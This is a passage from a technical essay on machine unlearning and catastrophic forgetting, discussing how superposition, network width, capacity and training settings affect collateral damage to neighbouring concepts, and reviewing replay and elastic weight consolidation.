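Each of the other features therefore loses a share equal to its squared overlap with u. In the pentagon, the two nearest features are 72 degrees away and lose about 10% each. The other two are 144 degrees away and lose about 65% each. Their overlap with u is negative, so it is harmless in ordinary use because the ReLU filters it out, but it still causes damage during removal.

Removal training is messier than deleting a direction, but damage also grew with the square of the overlap in the previous section's regression result. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to people and other entities in language models. It counts two entities as superposed if their representations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer, and argues that an update aimed at one will also shift the other. This definition covers pairs that share a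 direction by accident and pairs that share one because they are alike, and the two kinds of pair respond differently to extra width.

### Incidental overlap and shared structure

Two unrelated concepts overlap incidentally, because the layer has too few dimensions to keep everything apart. If their directions are random, their expected squared overlap is 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the layer. Rotating the layer so that the first concept lies along the first axis makes the overlap equal to the second concept's first coordinate. The squares of the second concept's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, which must therefore be 1/d.

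Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a theorem that when a space of d dimensions holds many more than d directions, at least one pair must overlap by about 1/√d or more, however carefully the directions are arranged. They trained a version of the toy model at many widths and found that the squared overlaps between common features fell as 1/d. In four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, they looked at the final grid of weights, which has one row for each word or piece of a word. The average squared overlap between rows also fell roughly as 1/d. With 50,000 rows there are more than a billion pairs, nearly all of them unrelated, so this average is weak evidence about related concepts such as cats and lions.

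Cats and lions overlap for another reason. Both are felines, and a network that represents what they have in common will give their directions a common part at any width. *MeGU* (2026), which proposes a removal method for image classifiers, calls the features that two concepts share "associated" and the rest "unique". As a simple model, let F be the feline direction, and let C and L be the directions for what is peculiar to cats and to lions:

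cat = √0.6 · F + √0.4 · C

lion = √0.6 · F + √0.4 · L

F, C and L each have length 1. C and L are random directions at right angles to F, so the overlap between cat and lion is 0.6 + 0.4(C · L), and its expected square is 0.36 + 0.16/(d − 1). The table shows the expected share of squared length that another concept loses.

| Edit and concept affected | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the whole cat direction: loss for an unrelated concept | 0.0020 | 0.00024 |
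| Delete the whole cat direction: loss for the lion | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Delete only what is peculiar to cats: loss for the lion | 0.0008 | 0.0001 |

When the edit deletes the whole cat direction, making the layer eight times wider cuts the loss for the unrelated concept to an eighth but barely reduces the loss for the lion. An edit that deletes only C (last row) does little damage to the lion, and less in the wider layer, but the network then represents a cat as a generic feline. Such an edit requires a method that can separate C from F. Gradient ascent on pictures of cats has no term that does this, since the pictures contain both.

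### What a wider network should protect

Extra width should protect a network's general quality more reliably than it protects closely neighbouring concepts. This prediction rests on a toy calculation and can be tested only by comparing networks of different widths that have forgotten the target concept to the same degree. Three complications could weaken or even reverse it.

Larger networks also store more features. Elhage and colleagues found that doubling the number of dimensions doubled the number of features the network learned, as long as there were plenty left to learn. Suppose a layer eight times wider holds eight times as many unrelated concepts. Deleting one direction then damages each concept an eighth as much, but the total damage is the same. A test that samples a fixed set of facts would still show less damage in the wider layer.

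Rare concepts may also gain less from a wider layer than common ones. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, about m²/2 features reached the small overlaps, where m is the width. That is about 131,000 features at width 512 and 8.4 million at width 4,096. The remaining, rarer features had larger overlaps, which need not shrink as the layer gets wider. Widening a layer could thus help a rare concept a great deal if it moves that concept into the group with small overlaps, and very little otherwise.

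The third complication is that extra capacity could help close neighbours. Elhage and colleagues found that when a network had enough room, it stored features that tend to occur together at right angles. With less room it stored them side by side, and with less still it merged them, keeping the combination (a + b)/√2 of two features a and b and dropping the difference (a − b)/√2. A network that has merged two concepts in this way cannot lose one and keep the other, whatever the method, but a network with more capacity might be able to. In some trained image classifiers, the representations of different classes become more orthogonal as the networks grow.

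These features are simpler than concepts. The paper's example of features that occur together is fur, ears and eyes. A wide network may represent fur and ears at right angles to each other, but the concepts "cat" and "lion" still share both features.

Parameter count also grows much faster than width. Liu and colleagues infer from the Chinchilla family of language models that the number of parameters grows as about the 2.52 power of width. A model with ten times as many parameters would then have layers only about 2.5 times as wide, and widening layers from 512 to 4,096 would take about 190 times as many parameters. They add that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters seem to have grown mainly in depth, which would leave incidental overlap largely unchanged.

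### How much a network can store

Capacity can also be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models from scratch on invented biographies, then calculated the fewest bits a model would need to reach its measured accuracy. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter across many depths, widths and types of data. After 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. Also at 100 exposures, mixing the useful text with seven times as much junk cut the capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20.

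In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings, so that the models could not save space by learning a general pattern, and found that they stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The figure varies with the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in small transformers trained on random labels, though storage still grew roughly in proportion to size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for language models.

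Given these figures, a shortage of total storage is unlikely to cause the damage when a removal is small. In Allen-Zhu and Li's data, the birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun in each biography come to about 48 bits, plus about 5 to pick out the name if there are five million people. Forty-eight such people, the number in Kaleem's forget set, take up about 2,500 bits. A model with 124 million parameters could store about 248 million bits, or about 100,000 times as much.

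Bits per parameter also do not measure overlap. Morris and colleagues report that a two-layer model of width 256 stored 4.01 bits in each of its 2.1 million parameters, while an eight-layer model of width 128 stored 3.89 bits in each of its 1.9 million. The models have similar capacities, but incidental overlap should be twice as large in the narrower one. Collateral damage could therefore differ even between models matched by storage, and comparing such models would be a good way to isolate the effect of width.

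Running out of capacity may matter more, because it changes what a model learns. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual examples until they were full, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns. A small model fills up sooner than a large one trained on the same text, so its knowledge of a concept may depend more on patterns that the concept shares with others. The theory in the previous section predicts that such patterns are harder to remove than memorised details. Large models also learn general patterns, so this is a difference of degree.

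Storage capacity also affects what a removal method can hide. Developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) estimates that a common type of adapter can store at least 2 bits in each of its parameters when added to one model with 1.5 billion parameters. An adapter therefore has ample capacity to learn when to withhold a concept, but the original weights still contain the concept, so detaching the adapter restores it.

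### Many weight settings fit the same data

A network is overparameterized if it has enough parameters that many different settings of them fit its training data perfectly. Some of those settings may fit the retain set without relying on the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) proposes choosing the simplest of these, for instance the one with the smallest weights.

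A model with two weights can show the idea. It scores an example by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. The features are (0.6, 0.8) for a cat and (1, 0) for a lion, so their overlap is 0.6, as before. Training on both, with a target score of 1, gives the weights (1, 0.5). The retain set includes the lion but not a lynx with features (0.8, 0.6), which the model has never trained on.

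| Stage | Weights | Cat | Lion | Lynx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Moved along the cat's features | (0.76, 0.18) | 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Moved at right angles to the lion's features | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Moved further along the cat's features | (0.4, −0.3) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Moved further at right angles to the lion's features | (1, −0.75) | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |

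The cat's score falls by the same amount in the second and third rows, but the lion is damaged only in the second. The third row's weights are the smallest that fit the lion, so training on the lion alone, starting from zero weights, would produce them. The cat still scores 0.6 with those weights, so pushing its score to zero goes further than retraining without the cat would. In the last row, the lion's score is still perfect, but the lynx's has fallen from 1.1 to 0.35, compared with 0.8 in the retrained model. As with random labels, protecting the retain set doesn't protect the neighbours outside it.

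Plain gradient steps have trouble reaching the third row. Block and colleagues prove that if a network fits every training example exactly, and the loss is lowest at an exact fit, then the gradients on both the forget set and the retain set are zero. A single update built from those gradients changes the weights only by whatever random noise the method includes. In practice the fit is rarely exact, and gradient ascent can increase the small remaining error. In the two-weight model, it does so by moving the weights along the cat's features.

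Their own method changes the weights only in directions that, to a first approximation, leave the outputs on a sample of retained examples unchanged. Among these changes, it chooses the one that makes the weights smallest, then alternates this step with ordinary training on retained data. They tested whether it could make a shallow network forget false points it had learned along with a sine curve. Each figure below is the median, over 20 runs, of the largest gap between the network's output and the true curve.

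| Passes through the data | Gradient ascent | Training on retained data only | Block and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 1.85 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.58 | 0.84 |

Gradient ascent ruined the curve even far from the false points. Training on retained data was much safer but slow to move away from the original solution, which already fitted that data. In another test, networks had to stop recognising digits by shape and use only colour. After ten passes, two older methods that combine the forget and retain sets matched the new method's perfect median score, so ordinary gradients can sometimes find a good solution.

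The argument applies poorly to large language models, which don't fit all their training text exactly. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), almost 2,000 for each parameter. Such a model has spare directions only relative to a retain set much smaller than its training text, and that set may leave out most of the neighbouring concepts.

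Unlike Block and colleagues, Alon and Dar (2025) compared networks of different sizes. In *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, they varied the width of several image classifiers and tuned each removal method separately for each width. They called a network overparameterized if its training error was below 0.1%. Methods usually worked better on these networks, improving privacy or removing the influence of bad examples with a reasonable loss of test accuracy. Narrow networks improved less for the accuracy they lost, and some looked private after removal only because they had memorised little to begin with.

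Alon and Dar also examined how removal changed the networks' decisions. In wide networks, decisions changed mainly around the removed examples and mostly stayed the same elsewhere. This supports the idea that extra parameters allow changes to be more local. But Alon and Dar removed individual pictures rather than whole concepts, and they measured retention mainly by accuracy on the overall test set. Their results therefore support the prediction about general quality better than any claim about neighbouring concepts such as lynxes.

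### A limit that doesn't depend on width

Even a network of unlimited width cannot erase every trace of a concept and keep everything correlated with it. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) works out how much can survive. Let X be the original representation, A the concept to erase and Z the representation after the edit. Perfect erasure means that Z contains no information about A. The information that Z keeps about X can then be at most

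H(X | A)

This is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once A is known. The result assumes finitely many possible representations, each belonging to a single value of A.

Suppose half of all animals are felines, and that 90% of felines and 10% of other animals have retractable claws. The representation records only whether an animal is a feline and whether it has retractable claws, and the edit must erase the first fact. The second fact carries 1 bit of information on its own, but once we know whether the animal is a feline, only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its claws remain. The edited representation can therefore hold at most 0.47 bits in total. This limit would be 1 bit if half of each group had retractable claws, and zero if all felines and no other animals had them.

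The bound can also overstate how much useful information an edit can keep. In this example, an edit can keep the full 0.47 bits by recording only whether the animal is typical of its group, meaning a feline with retractable claws or a non-feline without them. On its own, this record gives no information about whether a given animal has retractable claws.

The same paper shows that each bit of information kept beyond the limit leaks at least one bit about the erased concept. In its experiments on artificial data, older methods that edited representations linearly kept most of the information but left the concept detectable, while the non-linear ones removed the concept along with much of the other information.

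Most concept removal is not meant to erase the concept perfectly. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) studies networks trained to stop reporting one attribute while continuing to report others. It compares editing the shared representation with suppressing the readout, the weights that turn the representation into an answer. Suppressing the readout leaves the representation intact, so it can avoid the information limit, but the concept may be recoverable. Some of the collateral damage after a thorough removal may therefore result from removing the concept from the representation instead of hiding it.

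### Redundant copies and sparse networks

Extra capacity could also make removal harder. A large network may have room to store a fact in several places, each enough to answer questions about it. Removal training would then leave the fact in place unless it changed every copy. Changing them all would create more chances to damage other concepts that share their weights.

Whether larger models keep more copies is an open question, and the storage results are only indirect evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding each parameter to 8 bits did not reduce the 2 bits of knowledge it stored, while rounding to 4 bits cut the amount to 0.7. They conclude that a model near its limit must store knowledge very compactly across all its layers. An 8-bit parameter could hold at most four copies of its 2 bits of knowledge. A larger model trained on the same data has more room for copies because it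 is further below its limit.

Some evidence also suggests that having fewer weights can help. In *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) set 95% of the weights in an 18-layer image classifier to zero before removing one of its ten classes. In their theory, the upper bound on the distance between the weights after gradient ascent and those after retraining shrinks as more weights are fixed at zero. The table gives their results in per cent. Forgetting is the error on the removed class (100 after retraining), and retention is the accuracy on the remaining training pictures.

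| Removal method | Forgetting, full network | Forgetting, sparse network | Retention, full network | Retention, sparse network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on retained data only | 22.5 | 73.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Fisher forgetting (targeted noise) | 79.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| Influence unlearning | 87.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 97.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 93.1 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 87.7 |

In the first two rows, the sparse network forgot more with no measurable loss on the remaining pictures, which improves the trade-off. With gradient ascent, it forgot 5 points more but also lost 5 points more on the remaining pictures. When Jia and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a random tenth of the training data instead, the sparse network forgot less and kept more. Both gradient ascent results could come from stopping at different points on similar trade-off curves. None of these figures shows whether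 the classes most similar to the removed one lost the most.

A related method from the same paper shrinks unimportant weights while training only on retained data. In a later comparison that included it, Alon and Dar found that only methods that trained directly on the bad examples could make a wide network stop giving the answers it had learned from them. This is consistent with Block and colleagues' argument that training on retained data does little to change a network that already fits that data.

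Pruning removes connections between units but can leave the number of units in each layer unchanged. A sparse network with a twentieth of its original weights can therefore have as many dimensions as before for keeping concepts apart, so its success doesn't show that a narrow network would do as well.

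## Experiments on model size and forgetting when a network learns something new

In fine-tuning, developers train a finished model further on a new task or a new kind of text, which usually makes it worse at some things it could already do. Researchers have measured this damage across model sizes more often than the damage from removing a concept, and with better controls. Their results seem to conflict. Large image classifiers forget less than small ones, some large language models forget more than small ones, and other studies find no effect of size. Much of the conflict comes from differences in training settings and in how each study scores the damage.

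### Pretrained image classifiers

In their 2022 experiments, Ramasesh and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks. Their networks first learned to recognise airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The networks in the main comparison had already trained on about 14 million other images. While learning the second task, a vision transformer (an image network built much like a language model) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, and one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%. Larger ResNets, an older design, also forgot less than smaller ones, over a range of 14.0 to 62.6 million parameters.

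These comparisons use whole forgetting frontiers, so a badly chosen setting at one size is unlikely to explain the trend. But only the pretrained networks clearly benefited from size. The amount of pretraining data also mattered, although a mid-sized transformer pretrained on a sixteenth of the images still lost only about 3%.

Ramasesh and colleagues looked for an explanation in the layer just before the output. For each pair of classes, they took the inner product of the features of every picture in one class with those of every picture in the other, and summed the squares. They divided this sum by the geometric mean of the same sums within each class, which gives 0 for classes whose features are at right angles and 1 for classes whose features are identical. This overlap fell as the networks grew, as the theory of superposition would predict. It was also much lower in a pretrained 101-layer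 ResNet than in the same design trained from scratch. The layers of those two networks are equally wide, so extra dimensions can't explain the difference.

### Width, depth and how far the features move

In *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) varied width and depth separately in networks without pretraining. One simple network learned to read handwritten digits rotated to five different angles, one angle after another. Widening its layers from 32 to 2,048 units reduced its average forgetting from 36.9 to 26.7 percentage points. In an image classifier that learned 20 small tasks in a row, an eightfold increase in width reduced forgetting from 37.3 to 29.4 points. The wider networks also learned each new task slightly better, so their reduced forgetting was not a result of weaker learning. Adding layers either made no difference to forgetting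 or increased it.

Making the layers 64 times as wide reduced forgetting by little more than a quarter. If crowding, and the incidental overlap it causes, explained all the forgetting, the extra width should have removed most of it. Much of the remaining forgetting probably comes from the structure that a digit rotated by 22.5 degrees shares with the original at any width.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that capacity cannot be the whole explanation. A one-layer linear network and a two-layer linear network can represent the same functions if the hidden layer of the second is wide enough. But they constructed a pair of tasks on which the one-layer network forgets nothing and the two-layer network can forget, because gradient descent changes the two networks differently. In their experiments, the gradients of different tasks were closer to perpendicular in wider networks, which reduces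 the damage each training step does to other tasks.

A 2023 study by Wenger and colleagues then found that the benefit of width disappeared when the networks trained for longer. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, offer an explanation for both results. A network can learn a task by changing its internal features a lot, which theorists call rich training, or by hardly changing them and adjusting how it combines them, which they call lazy training. In their equations, the amount by which training moves the features is multiplied by

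γ / √N

where N is the width and γ is a number that divides the network's output. In the usual set-up γ is 1. Going from 64 units to 4,096 then cuts this factor to an eighth, so the wider network trains more lazily. Graldi and colleagues compared this with a set-up in which γ grows as γ₀√N. The factor is then just γ₀ and no longer depends on width.

Wider networks forgot less in the usual set-up, but width made almost no difference when γ₀ = 1. Across widths and values of γ₀, networks whose features moved more also forgot more. The best compromise between learning and forgetting came at γ₀ ≈ 0.1 for every width tested on CIFAR-10. Above that value, extra width did not help. In a repeat of Wenger's experiment, longer training moved the features further, which would explain why it cancelled the benefit of width. Earlier theory had shown that depth also increases feature movement, so the same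 explanation fits the results on depth.

Graldi and colleagues also tested the effect of pretraining by training networks on five tasks of 40 classes each, so that the networks learned reusable features from the first task. These features changed little during later tasks, even with rich training, and greater width again reduced forgetting. This reproduces the link between size and pretraining that Ramasesh and colleagues found. It also means that a wide network's advantage depends on how little the new training changes its features.

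### A formula for forgetting in language models

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, provide the most precise measurements for language models. They pretrained five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text. They then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, including scientific papers, emails, computer code and legal documents, with five amounts of new text and five proportions of the original web text mixed in. That made 1,500 runs. Forgetting was the rise in the model's loss on web text, measured at the point where the model predicted unseen text of the new kind best. A single formula fits the results:

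L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss on web text before fine-tuning and L is the loss afterwards. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of new text, and p is the proportion of web text in the mixture. The other five are constants fitted separately to each kind of text. For scientific papers from arXiv, A is 1,523, B is 544, α is 0.74, β is 0.30 and E is 0.06.

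The table applies the formula to 3 million tokens of arXiv papers. The last two columns show only the middle term, which depends on size.

| Parameters | Width | Pretraining tokens | Rise in loss, no web text mixed in | Rise in loss, 1% web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 512 | 5.1 billion | 0.31 | 0.078 |
| 109 million | 768 | 12 billion | 0.15 | 0.038 |
| 334 million | 1,024 | 33 billion | 0.066 | 0.017 |
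| 665 million | 1,536 | 66 billion | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| 1.27 billion | 2,048 | 100 billion | 0.024 | 0.006 |

The smallest model's rise is almost 13 times the largest model's. E adds another 0.06 to every model's loss. Bethune and colleagues attribute this increase to the learning rate, which was higher than at the end of pretraining and would have undone some progress even if training had continued on the original text.

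Mixing in 1% of web text makes 1 + Bp equal to 6.44, so a model forgets as if it had about 6.4 times as many parameters. The 41-million-parameter model then forgets slightly less than the formula predicts for a 260-million-parameter model trained without web text. The amount of new text matters less, since ten times as many tokens would only double the size-dependent term. A model about 2.5 times as large would offset that increase.

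Larger models also learned more. A companion formula for the loss on arXiv papers gives 2.39 for the smallest model and 1.91 for the largest, so the largest was better at both the old text and the new. Bethune and colleagues also expressed the damage as lost pretraining progress. Small models lost up to 80% of theirs, and although large models lost a smaller share, it represented more computing time because their pretraining had taken so much longer to compute.

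The benefit of size varied with the new text. The exponent α was 0.81 for a collection of books, so a tenfold increase in parameters would reduce the size-dependent term to about 15% of its original value. For a second collection of general web text, α was only 0.32, so the same increase would roughly halve the term.

However, the effect of N in the formula includes other differences between the models besides their number of parameters. Each model had 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so the largest was trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest. The two largest also had less than a third of the others' learning rate during both pretraining and fine-tuning, and a lower learning rate can reduce forgetting by itself. The formula therefore describes what happens when developers scale up a model in the usual way, and doesn't isolate the effect of adding parameters. Its average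 error is about 0.5% of the total loss. For a loss of 3, that is about 0.015, more than half of the size-dependent term for the largest model.

### Language models that forgot more as they grew

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend, with larger models forgetting more. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, an openly available language model, on five tasks in a row, such as simplifying text and writing headlines, and tested the models' general abilities after each task. On MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, the 1.1-billion-parameter model lost an average of 9.5% of its starting score. The loss rose steadily with model size, reaching 18.4% at 7.1 billion parameters.

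MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The smallest model started at 27.2% and ended at 23.8%, while the largest started at 33.1% and ended at 25.6%, so both finished close to the guessing level. The larger model lost more because only it had started well above that level, an explanation Luo and colleagues also suggest.

Reading comprehension is a better test because the models started further above chance. These questions have four options too. The last column below uses the same correction for guessing as the invented example of matched forgetting.

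| BLOOMZ model | Before | After all five tasks | Share of starting score lost | Share lost, counting only score above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 26% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 35% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 32% | 66% |

The correction reverses the trend. The largest model lost the smallest share of its above-chance ability and had the highest final score. These results therefore don't show that larger models are more fragile.

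Differences in starting scores less easily explain the results of a later study. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) trained adapters for four sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of language models, using only 1,000 examples of each new task. The table shows the models' average scores on six general tests before training, and how much those scores fell under three training procedures.

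| Qwen 2.5 model | Score before | Points lost, plain training | Share lost, plain training | Points lost, equal amount of web text added | Points lost, penalty for changing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 25% | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 26% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 31% | 8.5 | 2.0 |

After plain training, the largest model scored 47.4, slightly below the smallest model before training. The trend remains after a rough correction for chance. If guessing earns about 20 points on average across the six tests, the models lost 33%, 38%, 37% and 43% of their above-chance scores.

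But Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size in trial runs on the 3-billion-parameter model and used them for every size. Bethune and colleagues gave their larger models lower learning rates, which is common practice, so a learning rate that suits a 3-billion-parameter model may be too high for one with 14 billion. The last column supports this interpretation. When training included a penalty for changing the model's outputs, the losses were small and showed no steady trend with size. The models still gained 1.5 to 2.2 points on the new tasks, compared with 2.1 to 2.9 under plain training.

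*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) shows how much training settings affect forgetting. Its experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools, under two combinations of learning rate and batch size. One combination scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities. A developer who looked only at the new task would have picked the more damaging settings. Researchers who use one learning rate for all model sizes could easily produce a difference this large and attribute it to size.

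Larger models might also forget more because they fit the new material better. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) found that forgetting rose almost linearly as the loss on the new text fell. A linear fit explained 94.5% of the variation when the model was trained on a set of instructions and 97.4% when it was trained on recent news articles. Stopping early or training a smaller adapter did not reduce forgetting at a given loss.

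All these runs started from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and varied only the size of the adapter and the number of steps, so the line can't be used to compare models of different sizes. In Bethune and colleagues' experiments, larger models reached a lower loss on the new text and still forgot less. In Riemer and colleagues' plain runs, the 3-billion-parameter model learned slightly less than the 1.5-billion one but forgot much more. The line isn't fixed even for a single model, since Joshi and colleagues reached nearly the same gain with far less forgetting by changing the learning rate and batch size.

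### Comparisons with better controls

Other studies of large language models report little or no effect of size. *RL's Razor* (2025) plotted the whole trade-off between learning science questions and keeping earlier abilities for Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started with better general abilities, but the trade-off was otherwise unchanged. Riemer and colleagues included these three sizes in their tests, so the steep trend they found is probably not a fixed property of the models.

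*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting. The models came from three families and were all trained with one configuration, so a modest effect of size could be hard to see. A narrow measure can also miss much of the forgetting. In *CapTrack*, an 80-billion-parameter model trained on legal data scored 0.4% higher on a harder version of MMLU, but its score for stability across languages fell by 16.4%. Kalajdzievski reports a fine-tuned model whose accuracy on a reasoning test fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, though it gave the same answer as the original model on just 67.2% of the questions.

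*Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) reports that larger models forgot less when learning to translate new language pairs. A Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters forgot much less than one with 0.5 billion, and a specialised translation model with 0.6 billion parameters kept more language pairs intact than its 0.2-billion version.

None of these comparisons holds both the starting ability and the amount learned equal. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) held both equal, but with much smaller models. They pretrained models of several sizes until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them until all reached the same loss on Spanish text. The larger models forgot less. When the researchers added a strong penalty for changing the original predictions, some of the small models could not reach the target loss on Spanish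 text even after 100 passes through the data.

They attribute the effect of model size to spare capacity. In a second experiment, they kept the model at 6 million parameters and varied how much text it saw in pretraining. Longer pretraining led to more forgetting. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while one that had seen 20 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish without that loss. The larger models in the first experiment also had more parameters per token of pretraining text, because a larger model needs less text to reach a given loss, so both experiments varied the model's spare capacity.

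Ramasesh and colleagues found, by contrast, that longer pretraining always reduced forgetting in their image networks. Those networks may have had plenty of spare capacity, so more pretraining still improved their features. If so, forgetting could fall early in training and rise again as a model runs out of capacity. Most of Marek and colleagues' models had no more than 46 million parameters, so this remains untested at the scale of commercial models. I think their result is still the best evidence that size itself can reduce forgetting, because it doesn't depend on starting scores or on how much each model learned.

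### Replay and elastic weight consolidation

The two classic remedies for catastrophic forgetting are replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data, and elastic weight consolidation, which restricts changes to the weights.

Replay trains the network to keep its old answers. Bethune and colleagues did this by mixing in 1% web text, and in the table from Riemer and colleagues, adding web text cut the average loss from 15.4 points to 5.4. Developers often lack a model's original training data, but similar text can be enough. Riemer and colleagues used an open collection of web pages instead of the models' own pretraining data.

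Language models can also generate the old examples themselves. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters to add, reverse and sort digits and then to add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When they mixed in examples the model had generated before each new task, it forgot nothing. The approach also worked on a one-billion-parameter Llama model learning a language for designing computer chips. However, Riemer and colleagues found their own models' examples too uniform to help much, so the method may depend on how the text is generated.

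The training method used on replayed text also affects forgetting. Ordinary training teaches the model to predict the next word. Marek and colleagues got better results by penalising any change from the original model's probabilities for all possible next words. For the Llama model, ordinary training on substitute text led to more forgetting than using no replay, perhaps because the model also had to learn the new text. With the same text, the penalty almost eliminated forgetting. In their smaller models, replay also reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

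*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, a paper from 2016, introduced elastic weight consolidation. The method first estimates how important each weight is to the old task. It then trains on the new task with an added penalty for changing the important ones:

L = L_new + Σ (λ/2) · F_i · (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is the current value of weight i and θ_i* is its value after the old task. F_i is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log probability with respect to that weight, measured on the old task. It is large when a small change to the weight would greatly change the network's outputs on the old task. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its Fisher information is 100, but only 0.005 if it is 1. The network therefore learns the new task mostly by changing weights that mattered little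 to the old one.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on altered pictures of handwritten digits. They found much less forgetting than with plain training, but slightly worse learning of new tasks. Replay can reduce forgetting further. In earlier experiments that Ramasesh and colleagues cite, an 18-layer image classifier lost close to 40% on the first half of CIFAR-10 without any remedy, 20% with elastic weight consolidation and 5% with replay.

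Riemer and colleagues show that for small changes in the weights, a penalty on output probabilities is approximately a quadratic penalty weighted by the Fisher information. This makes it closely related to elastic weight consolidation, which treats each weight separately. The penalty on outputs also accounts for combinations of weights, so it can allow two weights to change together if their effects on the old answers cancel out.

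### What carries over to removal

Replay applies most directly to concept removal, because the retain terms in gradient difference and RMU are forms of it. The fine-tuning results suggest that even a little general text should protect a model's general quality, and that adding it may help more than using a larger model. But in these experiments the replayed text came from the same broad source as the text used to measure forgetting, or a similar one, so neighbouring concepts missing from a retain set may benefit much less. If the model generates the replay text itself, some of it will be about the target, and training on it without filtering would partly restore what was meant to be removed.

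Elastic weight consolidation has the opposite problem with concepts close to the one being removed. Penalizing changes to the weights that cats and lynxes share would protect both concepts if the penalty were strong and neither if it were weak. The method can separate the two only if the network also has weights that matter for cats but not for lynxes.

Spare capacity should matter less when a model is trained to remove a concept than when it learns something new. In Marek and colleagues' experiments, a model with little spare capacity lost English as it learned Spanish. Removing a concept requires little or no new learning, except perhaps of a refusal or a replacement answer, so large models may have less of an advantage in removal than in fine-tuning.

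The advantage of wide networks in lazy training may also not carry over to removal. RMU is designed to change a layer's features, and gradient ascent can move the weights a long way. Graldi and colleagues found that width stopped helping once training changed the features enough. If the same holds for removal, a wide network might protect other concepts during a light removal but not a thorough one.

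The language-model studies mostly measure general abilities or the loss on broad text. A large model that maintains these scores while training on legal text might still lose knowledge of related concepts when developers remove a particular one. Even a fine-tuning study that tested closely related concepts would be a poor guide to the effects of removal, because ordinary forgetting is worst when the old and new material are moderately similar, while removal should do the most harm to the closest concepts.

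*Memorization Without Overfitting*, by Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues, studied language models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. During further training, the models forgot some of the text they had memorised, but the amount they remembered stopped falling at a certain level. Larger models remembered more. In a removal experiment, a similar resistance to forgetting could preserve both the target and its neighbours, which is a further reason to compare models only when they have forgotten the target to the same degree.

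## Removal experiments in networks trained from scratch for the purpose

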